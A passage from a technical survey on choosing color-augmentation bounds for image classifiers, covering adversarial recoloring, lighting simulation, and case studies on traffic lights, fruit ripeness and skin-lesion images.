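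Adversarial color training also needs much more computation than jitter. ReColorAdv training requires 100 passes forward and back through the network for each recolored picture. Because half of each batch is recolored, a training step takes roughly fifty times as much work as an ordinary one. Generalized training needs at least 42 extra passes per batch, seven for each of the six changes. On ImageNet it took about three days on 64 Nvidia V100 processors, or about 4,600 processor-hours. Newer hardware would speed up both this and ordinary training by about the same factor.

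### Color reliance after pixel-norm training

Many robust networks available for download have had only pixel-norm training. There is evidence that these networks withstand small recolorings better than ordinary networks do, but not that they withstand large ones better.

In Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments, pixel-norm training protected against ReColorAdv better than training on ReColorAdv did. Accuracy under attack was 50.6% compared with 45.8%. When they limited the recoloring in RGB instead of CIELUV, the gap widened to 74.9% compared with 43.5%. The protection probably carries over because a slight recoloring is also a slight change to every pixel. However, pixel-norm training left clean accuracy 3.9 points lower than ReColorAdv training did.

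Large hue changes have a different effect. *The Shape of Events* compared 34-layer ResNets on ImageNet pictures at ten evenly spaced hues, including the original, and on grayscale copies. Noise training (second row) adds random noise to half of the training pictures.

| Training | Original colors | Average over ten hues | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Random noise | 74.4% | 62.6% | 63.3% |
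| Pixel-norm | 66.0% | 50.6% | 49.5% |

The pixel-norm network lost 15.4 points of accuracy under hue rotation, the largest drop among the nine networks compared, and 16.5 points without color. The ordinary network lost about 12 points in each case, even though it started with higher accuracy.

Part of this difference may come from how the networks were trained. The ordinary network was trained for 120 passes through the data with RandAugment, which applies random changes from a list that normally includes saturation and contrast. The pixel-norm network was trained for 50 passes, without RandAugment to avoid interfering with the attack. The ordinary network therefore had some training on altered colors that the pixel-norm network lacked.

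The tests by Hsiung and colleagues support the same conclusion, though less strongly. On ImageNet, the pixel-norm network lost about 39% of its correct answers under the worst hue, and the ordinary network lost 33%. On CIFAR-10, with the smaller of their two kinds of network, the losses were 19% and 14% of correct answers. However, the two ImageNet networks lost about the same number of percentage points of accuracy. Pixel-norm training fairly clearly does not remove reliance on color, but it is less certain that the training increases that reliance.

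Carletti and colleagues found evidence of greater reliance on overall color with two other tests. The first was the average-color test, where pixel-norm networks did better than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 1.1% to as much as 2.8% on CIFAR-100, and from 0.26% to as much as 0.43% on ImageNet for a 50-layer ResNet. These accuracies are far too low to be useful, but they show that the pixel-norm networks' answers depend somewhat more on overall color.

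The second test added a red, green, blue or white border to each picture. A border 5 pixels wide covers less than 9% of an ImageNet picture and leaves the object easy to recognize. It reduced accuracy more than twice as much for pixel-norm networks as for ordinary ones. A border also adds a strong edge, so the drop is not purely an effect of color. But the drop also varied more with border color for the pixel-norm networks, which an edge alone would not explain.

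A likely reason is that a pixel attack can disturb fine texture much more easily than color. If each pixel value can change by only 8 steps out of 255, a large red area stays red, while a faint pattern of feathers or fur may disappear. Training then shifts weight from texture to features that survive, such as color. *The Shape of Events* suggests the same explanation. Carletti and colleagues add that pixel-norm networks seem to use less of their capacity, because many of their internal features are nearly identical, and that this may lead them to rely on simple cues such as color.

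A third kind of recoloring provides weaker evidence. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) took a network that adds plausible colors to grayscale pictures and steered it until a ResNet output a chosen wrong label. They then tested the pictures on two larger ResNets, one ordinary and one with pixel-norm training. The pictures fooled the ordinary network 7% to 17% of the time and the pixel-norm network 10% to 19% of the time, depending on how closely the new colors had to follow the original ones. So pixel-norm training gave no clear protection against these larger recolorings.

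When Bhattad and colleagues removed the limits that kept the colors plausible, the attack often used colors typical of the wrong class. It tinted a whole scene green, like grass, to make the classifier label the picture a golf cart, and it turned a gray road blue to make the classifier label a car a tench, which is a kind of fish.

### Color-defined classes

Neither Laidlaw and Feizi nor Hsiung and colleagues report per-class accuracy after color training, and neither group trained models on flowers, bird species, signal lamps or skin. CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes of animals and vehicles that don't differ mainly in color. Color matters for some ImageNet classes, such as green snakes, but a 40-point loss on 20 of them would lower the average by only 0.8 points. That loss could easily be part of the 2.4-point difference from pixel-norm training, so the published averages may understate the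 loss for color-defined classes.

If training on every hue taught a model to ignore hue completely, the model would give the same answer for red and green lamps of the same shape and be right half the time. The robot that Watanabe and colleagues trained with random jitter over all hues came close to this, picking the correct one of two colored balls about as often as by chance. Searching the same range for the worst-case hue during training would presumably reduce accuracy at least as much.

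The nearest available results for flowers and birds come from pixel-norm training. *The Shape of Events* kept the features of its ImageNet networks fixed and trained a linear classifier on them for each of 19 other datasets. The pixel-norm network was less accurate than the ordinary network by 9.4 points on flowers, 3.4 on the CUB birds, 8.7 on car models and 9.1 on textures. The similar loss on car models suggests that the loss on flowers comes more from missing fine detail than from missing color.

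## Choosing which color changes to allow and how far

A color bound should cover the changes that a model will meet in use without reaching those that change the correct label. The following procedure looks for such a bound:

1. Name the physical cause of the unwanted variation, such as a wrong white balance, evening light, or paint that comes in many colors.
2. Choose a family of color changes that imitates this cause.
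3. Photograph the same objects repeatedly under the expected conditions, and measure how far their colors move.
4. Measure the label-changing distance for the classes that are closest in color.
5. Set the bound above the measured variation and below half the smallest label-changing distance.

The half-gap condition requires the bound on color changes to stay below half the color distance between two classes, because images from both classes can shift toward each other and meet in the middle.

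Suppose repeated photographs show hue shifts of up to 8 degrees, and the smallest hue difference that changes the label is 40 degrees. Any bound between 8 and 20 degrees then works. A bound of about 10 is better than one of 19, because the extra range covers shifts that rarely occur and may still weaken a useful cue.

If the unwanted variation is larger than half the label-changing distance, no single bound works. Fixing the camera's white balance or installing better lamps can sometimes reduce the variation.

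The procedure is meant for color changes caused by cameras, lighting or paint. An attacker can pick colors that never appear in photographs taken under normal conditions, so step 3 cannot establish how wide the bound needs to be against attacks.

### Measuring the variation and the distance

A raw file stores the sensor's values before white balance, so software can develop one file into many versions that reproduce different camera errors. Afifi and Brown used photographs developed at five white-balance settings, from 2,850 to 7,500 kelvins, and in two color styles, which gives ten versions of each scene. Changes in the scene's lighting require new photographs. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, used a collection of a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 different lighting conditions.

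Comparing the average color of the same patch of surface in each version with its color in a reference photograph measures the variation. Hue wraps around at 360 degrees, so hues of 355 and 5 degrees are 10 degrees apart, not 350. Nearly gray patches are best left out because their hue is unstable. The 95th percentile of the differences is a more sensible target than the maximum, which may come from a single bad photograph.

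Wong and Kolter also define a test that can show whether a family of changes suits its cause. Take two photographs $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ of the same scene, and let $\mathcal{S}(x)$ be every version of $x$ that the family allows. The family passes with error $\delta$ if it contains some $x'$ with

$$d(x', \tilde{x}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two pictures. They developed the test for learned families, but it works for hue shifts or tints too. If the best hue shift still leaves a large error, a wider hue bound will not help, and the family is wrong. If the error is small, the size of the best shift is also the measurement that step 3 calls for.

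The pairs of classes that a grayscale network confuses are a good place to start measuring the label-changing distance. People who know the classes can look at examples of each class recolored in small steps and say when the label stops being correct. The distance has to be in the same units as the variation, such as degrees of hue or multipliers for the color channels.

Some classes have no gap in color between them. A hue shift of only a degree or two may be enough to make people call an orange-red lamp amber, so no useful limit on the shift can preserve the correct label for every image. A practical compromise is to ignore the few percent of images closest to the class boundary when setting the limit, but some training images will then have wrong labels, and the number of ignored images should be recorded.

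### Free hue rotation

Hue rotation imitates differences in paint or dye reasonably well, since a car or a shirt can be almost any hue, but it imitates colored light poorly.

Afifi and Brown compared hue jitter with better imitations of white-balance errors by fine-tuning AlexNet, a 2012 network, on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of augmentation. HSV jitter shifts the hue and rescales saturation and value, while RGB jitter adds a random amount to each channel. Their own method starts with 1,797 reference photographs for which the effect of a wrong white-balance setting is known, finds the 25 most similar in color to the input picture, and blends their effects. The test pictures came from 518 raw photographs.

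| Augmentation | Correct white balance | Wrong white balance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| HSV jitter | 79.0% | 77.1% |
| RGB jitter | 79.1% | 77.9% |
| White-balance emulation | 79.9% | 78.8% |

Emulation recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, and HSV jitter recovered about two thirds. With only 518 underlying photographs, the differences of about a point between the augmentations could be chance. The hue jitter was extreme, with a standard deviation of 0.6, which covers practically every hue if the unit is a full turn of the color circle, as in much software. Jitter that wide is tolerable for the classes in CIFAR-10 but not for telling red lamps from green ones. Emulation gave at least as much protection without arbitrary hues.

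### Sampling the color of the light

A simpler way to imitate colored light is to multiply the red, green and blue channels by the color of a plausible lamp or sky. Planckian Jitter, the augmentation by Zini and colleagues, takes these colors from a black body, an idealized object that glows according to its temperature. Planck's law gives the strength of its light at each wavelength $\lambda$:

$$\sigma_T(\lambda) = \frac{2\pi h c^2}{\lambda^5\left(e^{hc/(kT\lambda)}-1\right)}$$

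Here $T$ is the temperature in kelvins, $h$ is Planck's constant, $c$ is the speed of light and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Low temperatures give orange light and high ones give bluish light. For each training picture, the program does the following:

1. It picks a temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 K and calculates the spectrum from 400 to 700 nanometers in steps of 10.
2. It converts the spectrum to a color, using standard measurements of how human eyes respond to each wavelength.
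3. It sets the lightness of that color to 50 on the CIELAB scale of 0 to 100, so that only the tint varies, and converts the result to red, green and blue values $(R_T, G_T, B_T)$.
4. It multiplies the picture's channels by these values: $(R', G', B') = (R\,R_T,\; G\,G_T,\; B\,B_T)$.
5. It changes the brightness and contrast.

Step 4 as written makes the picture much darker, because a neutral light with a lightness of 50 has a value of about 0.47 in every channel. Dividing the light's three channel values by $G_T$ first avoids this. The multipliers for red, green and blue are then about 1.41, 1 and 0.58 at 3,000 K, and about 0.90, 1 and 1.28 at 15,000 K.

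Zini and colleagues tested the resulting features on images of produce and birds under simulated lights. Accuracy was nearly constant from 4,000 to 14,000 K, whereas with default jitter it fell as the light moved away from white. The test lights came from the same formula as the training lights, so accuracy may be lower under real lamps.

A 1,000 K step in color temperature changes the tint much more at 3,000 K than at 14,000 K. Photographers often use the reciprocal, a million divided by the temperature, which runs from 333 at 3,000 K through 154 at 6,500 K to 67 at 15,000 K. If a program draws temperatures evenly from this range, only 29% of its lights fall below 6,500 K, where the tint is warmer, although those temperatures cover two thirds of the range on the reciprocal scale. Drawing the reciprocal evenly would be better for a camera used mostly under indoor lamps.

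Black-body colors run only from orange to blue, so covering the green or pink tint of some fluorescent and LED lamps would need a small extra variation in the green channel. Multiplying the channels is also only approximate on finished photographs, and Afifi and Brown found that correcting white balance this way gave inadequate results.

Tinting affects dull colors most, so the full range of color temperatures may be safe for classifying signal lamps but far too wide for telling a white bird from a cream one. Hue rotation affects vivid colors most, so it is riskier for the lamps than for the birds.

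### Bounds in perceptual color spaces

The attack by Laidlaw and Feizi allows a separate bound for each of the three axes of CIELUV, which is useful when the cause of a color change affects one axis more than the others. A passing cloud changes lightness a lot and color only a little, so lightness can have a wide bound and the two color axes narrow ones. If the classes differ along one color axis, only that axis needs the tightest limit. Laidlaw and Feizi also tried HSV, but a worst-case search requires calculating how the result responds to small changes, and the conversion from RGB to HSV makes this difficult. Random jitter avoids this problem because it doesn't require that calculation.

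A color-difference formula replaces the three limits with one. The simplest is the straight-line distance in CIELAB, whose axes are lightness $L$, green to red $a$, and blue to yellow $b$:

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L)^2 + (\Delta a)^2 + (\Delta b)^2}$$

Such a bound is the same in every direction, so the hue shift it allows depends on the chroma $C = \sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, the color's distance from gray. A change of size $d$ can turn the hue angle by at most $\arcsin(d/C)$. With $d=5$, the limit is 7 degrees for a fairly strong color with chroma 40 and 30 degrees for a dull one with chroma 10. If $d$ exceeds the chroma, the change can produce any hue.

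A color-difference formula suits tasks in which the classes are about equally far apart in all directions of color space. When the unwanted variation has a known direction, as with warm and cool light, a bound that follows that direction makes better use of the distance between classes.

### Learning the allowed changes from photographs

Instead of choosing a family by hand, Wong and Kolter train a network to produce one. The training data are pairs of photographs that show the same scene under different conditions. The network $g$ takes a photograph $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$, and it learns to output the other photograph of the pair. The allowed changes are then

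$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\, g(z,x) : \lVert z \rVert \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ has no natural unit such as degrees, so it has to come from data. For blur, weather and similar changes to CIFAR-10 pictures, Wong and Kolter set it at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the values that real pairs required.

They also learned a set of lighting changes and trained networks to label the material at each point of a picture. The last column gives accuracy under the worst lighting within the largest bound.

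| Training | Real lighting changes | Worst learned lighting |
|---|---|---|
| One lighting only | 37.2% | 14.9% |
| All the real photographs | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| Random learned lighting | 41.5% | 24.7% |
| Worst learned lighting | 41.7% | 35.4% |

Training on the worst learned lighting helped most in the worst case, but it was 3.5 points less accurate under real lighting changes than training on all the photographs. If photographs under the expected lights exist and no one is attacking the model, training on them directly seems better.

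Paired photographs are useful when color defines the class because both show the same tomato on the same day, so the difference between them cannot include ripening. This guarantee applies only to changes like those in the pairs, and a large $\varepsilon$ can still produce colors that no pair contained.

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) presents a method that learns, without paired pictures, to make pictures from one collection resemble those from another, such as turning sunny street signs into snowy ones. A classifier can then train on random outputs, the worst of several random outputs, or the worst output found by a step-by-step search.

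Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports a test of this approach with hue, using house numbers from SVHN and the same pictures with inverted colors. Compared with the ordinary methods, training on the worst of several random outputs was slightly more accurate, but training on random outputs or on the result of the step-by-step search was less accurate. Robey's explanation is that house numbers already come in many colors, so an ordinary network has little left to learn about hue. This is a reason to check how much color variation the training set already has before adding more.

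The same experiments show that a learned change can include more than its name suggests. A network trained to brighten house numbers also changed their hues and background colors. Another, meant to learn to erase parts of the picture, mostly changed the colors instead. These unintended changes were harmless for digits but could be serious for fruit. If the brighter set of images happens to contain more ripe fruit, the network may learn to make fruit look riper as well as brighter.

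### Traffic lights

*AnchorReasoning* lists the hue ranges it uses to classify traffic lights. The values are on a scale of 0 to 180, so doubling them gives degrees.

| State | Published range | In degrees | Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0–25 and 160–180 | 320 to 50, through 0 | 5° |
| Yellow | 20–50 | 40 to 100 | 70° |
| Green | 50–95 | 100 to 190 | 145° |

The centers of red and yellow are 65 degrees apart, so hue shifts of more than half that, 32.5 degrees, can make them overlap. PyTorch's hue setting of 0.1 is too wide because it allows shifts of up to 36 degrees. It can move a central red to 41 degrees and a central yellow to 34, so hues from 34 to 41 degrees can appear in training under both labels. The Albumentations default of 40 degrees is also more than half the 75-degree gap between yellow and green.

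These thresholds only approximate the real distributions of lamp colors, and they overlap between 40 and 50 degrees. The rules matched human labels for 97.81% of 11,318 lights, but they found only 42% of the yellow lights in one part of the data and 59% in another. Relaxing the yellow thresholds raised the share found in the first part from 42% to 87%, but then only 6% of the lights labeled yellow were yellow, because many red lights also met the relaxed thresholds. Many red lamps evidently look partly yellow in photographs, so the usable gap is smaller than 65 degrees. The developers left the yellow labels to people.

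Hue ranges also differ between places and cameras. Gupta and Cosgun (2024), in *Audio-Visual Traffic Light State Detection for Urban Robots*, measured pedestrian signals in video from a walking robot and found red at 340 to 360 degrees and green at 150 to 200. They cite an earlier study of vehicle signals in Hangzhou that put green at 80 to 140 degrees. That range does not overlap with their green, and its lower end would count as yellow in *AnchorReasoning*. The distance therefore has to be based on the cameras and signals the model will use.

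Pedestrian signals with only red and green allow much larger changes in hue. Gupta and Cosgun measured red and green ranges whose nearest edges are 140 degrees apart, so a bound of 36 degrees is well below half the gap. Counting pixels within these ranges gave the right state in 96.7% of video frames, compared with 90.5% for a network trained to detect red and green signals directly. The ranges came from the same video, which probably inflates the 96.7%.

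For vehicle signals, changing the tint is better than shifting the hue. A lamp emits its own light, so the color of the sky matters little, but the camera's white balance still tints it in the picture. The table shows three plausible lamp colors after applying the multipliers for the warmest and coolest black-body lights, with values capped at 1.

| Lamp (red, green, blue values) | Original hue | At 3,000 K | At 15,000 K |
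|---|---|---|---|
| Red (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0° | 3° | 357° |
| Amber (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) | 43° | 35° | 48° |
| Green (0.1, 0.8, 0.5) | 154° | 133° | 167° |

The three lamps never share a hue, even over the full temperature range. To cover the green lamp's 21-degree shift, hue jitter would have to allow 21 degrees for every color, and the red and amber lamps could then end up with almost the same hue. Channel scaling moves each color only as far as the tint would.

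Overexposure is a separate cause of color change and needs its own treatment. Suppose a red lamp should produce channel values of 2.0, 0.6 and 0.2, but the camera cuts off values above 1. It records 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, and the hue moves from 13 to 30 degrees. With twice as much light, both red and green reach the limit, and the hue becomes 60 degrees, which is yellow. This could be one reason why so many red lamps were mistaken for yellow ones under the relaxed rules. Because the shift is always toward yellow, a symmetric hue bound imitates it badly. In the worst cases, the color in the picture is wrong and a model needs another cue.

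Lamp position is that cue on an upright signal with three lamps. A picture with the top lamp lit never becomes identical to one with the bottom lamp lit, however the colors change, so in principle a model can withstand any hue shift and still be right. But the cue is missing in several common situations:

- The signal has a single lamp, such as a flashing red or amber beacon.
- It is dark, and the housing is invisible.
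- An earlier step has cropped the picture to the lit lamp.
- The signal is horizontal, and the training program mirrors pictures at random, which swaps left and right.

If any of these cases will occur in use, the bound on color changes has to suit images where position is unavailable. A team can switch off the mirroring, but in some images the housing will still be too dark to see.

### Fruit ripeness

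Choosing which color changes to allow is harder for ripeness stages than for signal lamps because the stages are ordered steps in a continuous process, and neighboring stages have similar colors. Rizzo, Marcuzzo and colleagues (2022), in *Fruit Ripeness Classification*, note that people usually assign the stage by eye, for example by comparing the peel with a color chart. When they use a chart, color almost completely determines the label.

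Food scientists measure peel color with a colorimeter and often report it as a hue angle in CIELAB, where yellow is near 90 degrees and green near 180. These angles are not HSV hues. In *Potential of UVC germicidal irradiation in suppressing crown rot disease*, the hue angle of Berangan bananas fell from 124.4 to 96.0 degrees as they ripened, while lightness rose from 54.3 to 67.4 and chroma from 27.9 to 40.0.

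On a standard screen, the first and last of these colors have HSV hues of roughly 85 and 49 degrees. Ripening therefore shifts the hue by about 36 degrees, which is the largest shift that PyTorch's hue setting of 0.1 allows. Jitter at that setting can give the greenest banana the hue of the ripest one while keeping the label "unripe".

Even a model that only has to separate these two extremes needs a bound below 18 degrees. Rizzo and colleagues describe a four-stage scheme for bananas. If the stages divided the 36 degrees evenly, neighboring stages would be 12 degrees apart and the bound would have to stay below 6 degrees, or a PyTorch setting of about 0.016. The Ultralytics default of 5.4 degrees would be just below that limit.

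Real stages are not evenly spaced, as measurements of papayas show. In *Monitoring Free Radical Formation in Isolated Papaya Mitochondria During Ascorbic Acid Synthesis*, the averages for three stages were as follows:

| Papaya stage | CIELAB hue angle | Distance to next stage | Half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 122.3° | 19.4° | 9.7° |
| Unripe | 102.9° | 6.3° | 3.2° |
| Ripe | 96.6° | – | – |

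A single bound on hue shifts for all three ripeness stages has to stay below 3.2 degrees of hue angle, although the bound could be three times as large for green papayas alone. These limits are based on distances between stage averages, so separating the individual fruits with the most similar hues requires an even smaller bound. Lightness also differed, from about 50 in green fruit to 73 in ripe fruit, so wide brightness jitter can remove a second useful cue.

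A bound or threshold measured on one variety may also be wrong for another. *In vitro examination of starch digestibility of Saba banana* reports a hue angle of 105.7 ± 1.8 degrees for Saba bananas at the first of five stages of maturity. Berangan bananas reach that angle only after much of their color change has occurred.

A change in lighting can easily shift hue by more than such small distances. At 3,000 K, channel scaling moves the hue of the green Berangan banana from 85 to 45 degrees, below the 49 degrees of the ripe one in neutral light. The full black-body range kept the hues of the three signal lamps separate, but it is too wide even for the two extremes of ripening. With a range of 5,000 to 8,000 K, the ripe banana stays between 42 and 51 degrees and the green one between 67 and 95. The stages in between would probably still overlap.

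A bound on color difference does not solve this. The two banana colors are about 24 CIELAB units apart, while the warmest black-body light shifts a mid-gray by about 40. A bound wide enough to allow that light would also allow the full color change of ripening.

The overlap is less serious if the picture shows something of known color. A white tray looks orange under warm light, and a network can learn to use it to correct for the lighting, but a tight crop of the peel removes that reference. Rizzo and colleagues warn that the same fruit gives different color values on different cameras and that accurate imaging needs even lighting. In a packing plant, fixed lamps and a fixed white balance can make the unwanted variation small enough for a narrow bound. Controlling the variation is much harder in an orchard, where no bound may work.

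Other cues help only at some stages of ripeness. *Non-Destructive Banana Ripeness Detection Using Shallow and Deep Learning*, a review, lists brown spots and firmness among the possible signs of ripeness but calls the change from green to yellow a crucial visual cue. Brown spots can identify an overripe banana but do little to separate a green one from a yellow-green one, and a camera cannot measure firmness directly.

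Experiments that vary the limit on hue shifts in ripeness grading are hard to find. *Measuring the Ripeness of Fruit with Hyperspectral Imaging and Deep Learning* (2021) describes networks for avocados and kiwis trained with rotation, flipping, noise and random cuts, chosen because "each of these doesn't change the label". The choice is sensible, but without a comparison it does not show how much color changes would have reduced accuracy.

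The closest test is on a different task. *CAppleNet* (2026) describes a detector that finds the stem cavity and the calyx, the two ends of an apple, in several varieties. To make the detector less sensitive to color differences between varieties, its developers raised the saturation jitter from 0.7 to 0.9 and the brightness jitter from 0.4 to 0.6. The results were mixed, even though color is mostly unwanted variation in this task. A more direct experiment for ripeness would train the same network with hue bounds of 0, 6, 18 and 36 degrees and count the confusions between neighboring stages.

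## Setting color bounds for skin images

Color bounds are hard to set for skin images because lighting, cameras and skin tone vary without changing the diagnosis, while redness, blue-gray areas and the number of colors in a lesion are signs of disease. These colors are so close together that the unwanted variation can exceed half the color distance that would change the label. When it does, the usual procedure gives no single safe bound.

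### Diagnostic colors and ordinary variation

Doctors distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole partly by whether the lesion has several colors, as Goyal, Knackstedt and colleagues (2019) explain in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Classification for Diagnosis of Skin Cancer*. Doctors also use a checklist that includes a blue-whitish veil over part of the lesion. Most melanomas are black, but some are reddish, pink or the color of normal skin.

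A bluish tint can also come from the lamp. Many skin datasets consist of dermoscopic images, which are close-ups taken through a magnifying lens with its own light. *Convolutional Neural Network Committees for Melanoma Classification* (Vasconcelos and Vasconcelos, 2017) describes two lighting conditions in one such dataset, one whitish and one bluish.

Aoki, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how small the differences in redness are in *Quantifying Erythema and Skin Tone Variation in Cutaneous Rashes*. They used a color meter on 44 patients with rashes and compared the reddest part of the rash with the inner upper arm.

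| CIELAB axis | Unaffected skin, average (range) | Rash, average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 60.6 (40 to 73) | 52.1 (29 to 86) |
| Green to red | 7.5 (−1 to 17) | 13.1 (0 to 24) |
| Blue to yellow | 15.7 (6 to 27) | 15.2 (6 to 23) |

On a standard screen, the two average colors have HSV hues of about 26 and 18 degrees, so half the gap between them is about 4 degrees. For a picture that shows only a patch of skin, even the Ultralytics default of 5.4 degrees is too wide, and PyTorch's hue setting of 0.1 is nine times too wide.

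A small white balance error can also make unaffected skin appear as red as a rash. If the error raises the red channel of the finished photograph by 10%, average unaffected skin moves from 7.5 to about 14 on the green-to-red axis, while the average rash without the error is at 13.1. But the error also moves the rash in the same photograph to about 19.5, so the difference between them hardly changes.

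A bound on color changes to the whole picture can therefore be wider than a bound on changes to the lesion alone, as long as the picture also shows healthy skin. Even when compared with healthy skin, redness is an unreliable sign. The difference in redness between rash and arm averaged 5.6 units, with a standard deviation of 6.5. If the differences were roughly normally distributed, about one rash in five was no redder than the patient's arm.

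### Random color changes for melanoma

Perez, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2018) came closest to a controlled test of color jitter on skin images in *Data Augmentation for Skin Lesion Analysis*. They trained three kinds of network on 2,000 dermoscopic images to distinguish melanoma from other lesions, with six runs for each setting. One recipe multiplied saturation, contrast and brightness by random factors between 0.7 and 1.3, and a second added hue shifts of up to 36 degrees in either direction. They compared the recipes by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher melanoma score than a randomly chosen other lesion.

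The recipe with hue shifts had the higher AUC for all three networks. This is surprising, because a shift of 36 degrees can turn average skin pink or greenish yellow. However, both recipes did worse than no augmentation in one comparison, which averaged a ResNet's predictions over 144 crops of each test image. Random cropping and geometric distortion helped more consistently.

This may be because some signs of melanoma survive a hue shift. A lesion with three colors usually still has three after every hue has moved by the same angle, and its outline stays the same. A blue-whitish veil changes color but still differs from the brown around it. With only 2,000 training images, the networks may also have benefited from the added variety, as seemed to happen with flowers.

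The result does not transfer to rashes, where redness matters more. It also does not show that 36 degrees is the best limit, because Perez and colleagues tested only one hue range. Their best combination added cropping, distortion and mirroring to the color changes and reached an AUC of 0.882 with the ResNet, but they did not test it without the color changes.

Vasconcelos and Vasconcelos chose a method that follows the colors of the dataset. Dermoscopic images occupy a small part of the color spectrum, and a free hue shift easily leaves it. Their program first finds the principal axes of the training set's colors, which are the directions in RGB space along which the colors vary most. It then changes a color $c$ to

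$$c' = c + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \alpha_i \lambda_i p_i, \qquad \alpha_i \sim N(0,\; 0.2^2)$$

Here $p_i$ is the direction of axis $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the colors along it, and $\alpha_i$ is a random number with a standard deviation of 0.2. To choose 0.2, they showed a specialist samples with larger and larger changes. The pictures looked unnatural above that value.

It is a good idea to ask a specialist whether the diagnosis still holds after the color change, because a lesion can look natural and still have lost the bluish area that made it suspicious. The principal axes are also computed without the labels. Lesions are usually darker than the skin around them, so the axis with the most variation probably runs from light to dark and mixes exposure and skin tone with the darkness of the lesion.

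The value 0.2 is not a strict limit, since about 5% of the random numbers on each axis will be larger than 0.4 in magnitude. Another team cannot simply copy it, because the size of the change also depends on the variance of the dataset and on whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. Vasconcelos and Vasconcelos report no separate result for the color changes, so the effect of those changes on accuracy is unknown.

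### Re-lighting with estimated illuminants

Another approach takes the allowed lighting from the dataset itself. Galdran, Alvarez-Gila and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Color Augmentation Techniques for Deep Skin Image Analysis*, proceed as follows:

1. For each of 2,000 training images, a program estimates the color of the light. It assumes that the colors in a scene average out to gray, with extra weight on bright areas.
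2. It divides the image's channels by that color, which gives a white-balanced version.
3. During training, it picks the estimated light of a random training image and multiplies the white-balanced version by it.

The program also varies the brightness curve slightly. At test time, it re-lights each image several times and combines the predictions.

In principle, this produces only lighting that actually occurs. But Galdran and colleagues report that most of their estimated lights were reddish or yellowish, and warn that the program may have mistaken the skin's own color for a reddish light. This mistake is likely when skin fills the picture. If one photograph shows only average unaffected skin and another only average rash, correcting them under the gray assumption turns both gray, leaving only a difference in lightness. Re-lighting can then give one patient's skin the redness of another's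 while keeping the original diagnosis.

On 150 validation images, the method had an AUC of 0.791 for melanoma and 0.954 for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The method was not also tested without re-lighting, so these scores do not show whether re-lighting helped.

Saha, Prasad and Thabit (2020), in *Leveraging Adaptive Color Augmentation in Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that random re-lighting can produce oversaturated, artificial-looking images. Their program accepts a new light only if its RGB distance from the image's own light is 40% of the distance to the farthest light in the dataset, and the re-lit image's mean saturation is between 15 and 115, the range of most of the original images. Otherwise, it tries another light. Training then uses equal numbers of original and re-lit images.

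The saturation limit is useful because it rejects images with implausibly strong colors. The 40% rule is harder to justify because it requires a change of a certain size instead of setting a maximum, and a single unusual image can increase that size for many others by moving the farthest light outward.

The evidence for this method comes from segmentation (outlining the lesion), not from diagnosis. On the 2018 test set of a public skin-imaging challenge, the outlines had a Dice score of 0.891, where 1 means perfect overlap with the expert's outline. Recoloring a blue-gray area brown can remove a sign of melanoma and still leave the outline correct. Saha and colleagues did not report a run without color augmentation, so its benefit is uncertain even for segmentation.

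### Color constancy as preprocessing

Color constancy methods estimate the color of the light in each image and correct for it, so that every image looks as if it were taken under neutral light. Goyal and colleagues recommend these methods for datasets from several clinics and cite earlier studies in which the methods improved classification.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Dermoscopic Image Feature Representation Learning for Melanoma Classification*, compared several color constancy methods and chose Max-RGB, which assumes that the highest value in each channel comes from a white surface. They applied it to images both in training and in use. Their basic network had an AUC of 0.922 on a large melanoma dataset, but they report no result without color constancy.

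A wrong estimate of the light does more direct harm here than in augmentation because it also changes the image the network diagnoses. If a close-up contains no white surface, Max-RGB may treat the palest skin as white and remove part of its color. A reference card of known color in the picture or a fixed calibration for each dermatoscope would avoid this guess.

### Separating skin color from the lesion

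*Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* (Yang, Rezk and colleagues, February 2026) presents a more elaborate method. It treats the skin color in a photograph as the joint result of skin tone, blood flow, lighting and camera settings, rather than estimating only the lighting.

One network compresses the image's color into a short code. A second network reconstructs the image from this code and a colorless copy. Because the code is short, it mainly keeps the overall color, while the colorless copy supplies the shape and texture. Replacing the code recolors the skin. The program makes the colorless copy with a randomly varying formula because ordinary grayscale conversion would reveal how dark the skin was.

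A final step protects local colors such as scars and ink marks. If the reconstruction of a pixel differs from the original by $e$, on a scale where each channel runs from 0 to 1, the program rejects this share of the proposed color change:

$$w = \left(\frac{\max(e - 0.1,\; 0)}{0.9}\right)^2$$

This step protects strong local colors much better than faint ones. In Aoki and colleagues' measurements, the average rash and the average unaffected skin are about 0.14 apart on this scale. If the network reconstructed such a rash as unaffected skin, the program would reject just 0.2% of the change, and the redness would be lost. So the step may well preserve a dark blue area in a melanoma but not mild inflammation.

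Yang, Rezk and colleagues tested two uses of the method for classifying lesions as malignant or benign. For augmentation, they gave the training images skin colors taken from unlabeled test images. For normalization, they gave every image the average color of the training set. They compared both with an earlier method that generates images of darker skin. The new method's figures are averages of ten training runs, while the earlier method's figure comes from its developers.

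| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 77.2% | 1.4 |
| Normalization | 76.4% | 3.6 |
| Earlier method | 76.1% | 1.8 |
| Normalization with ordinary grayscale copies | 72.2% | 1.5 |

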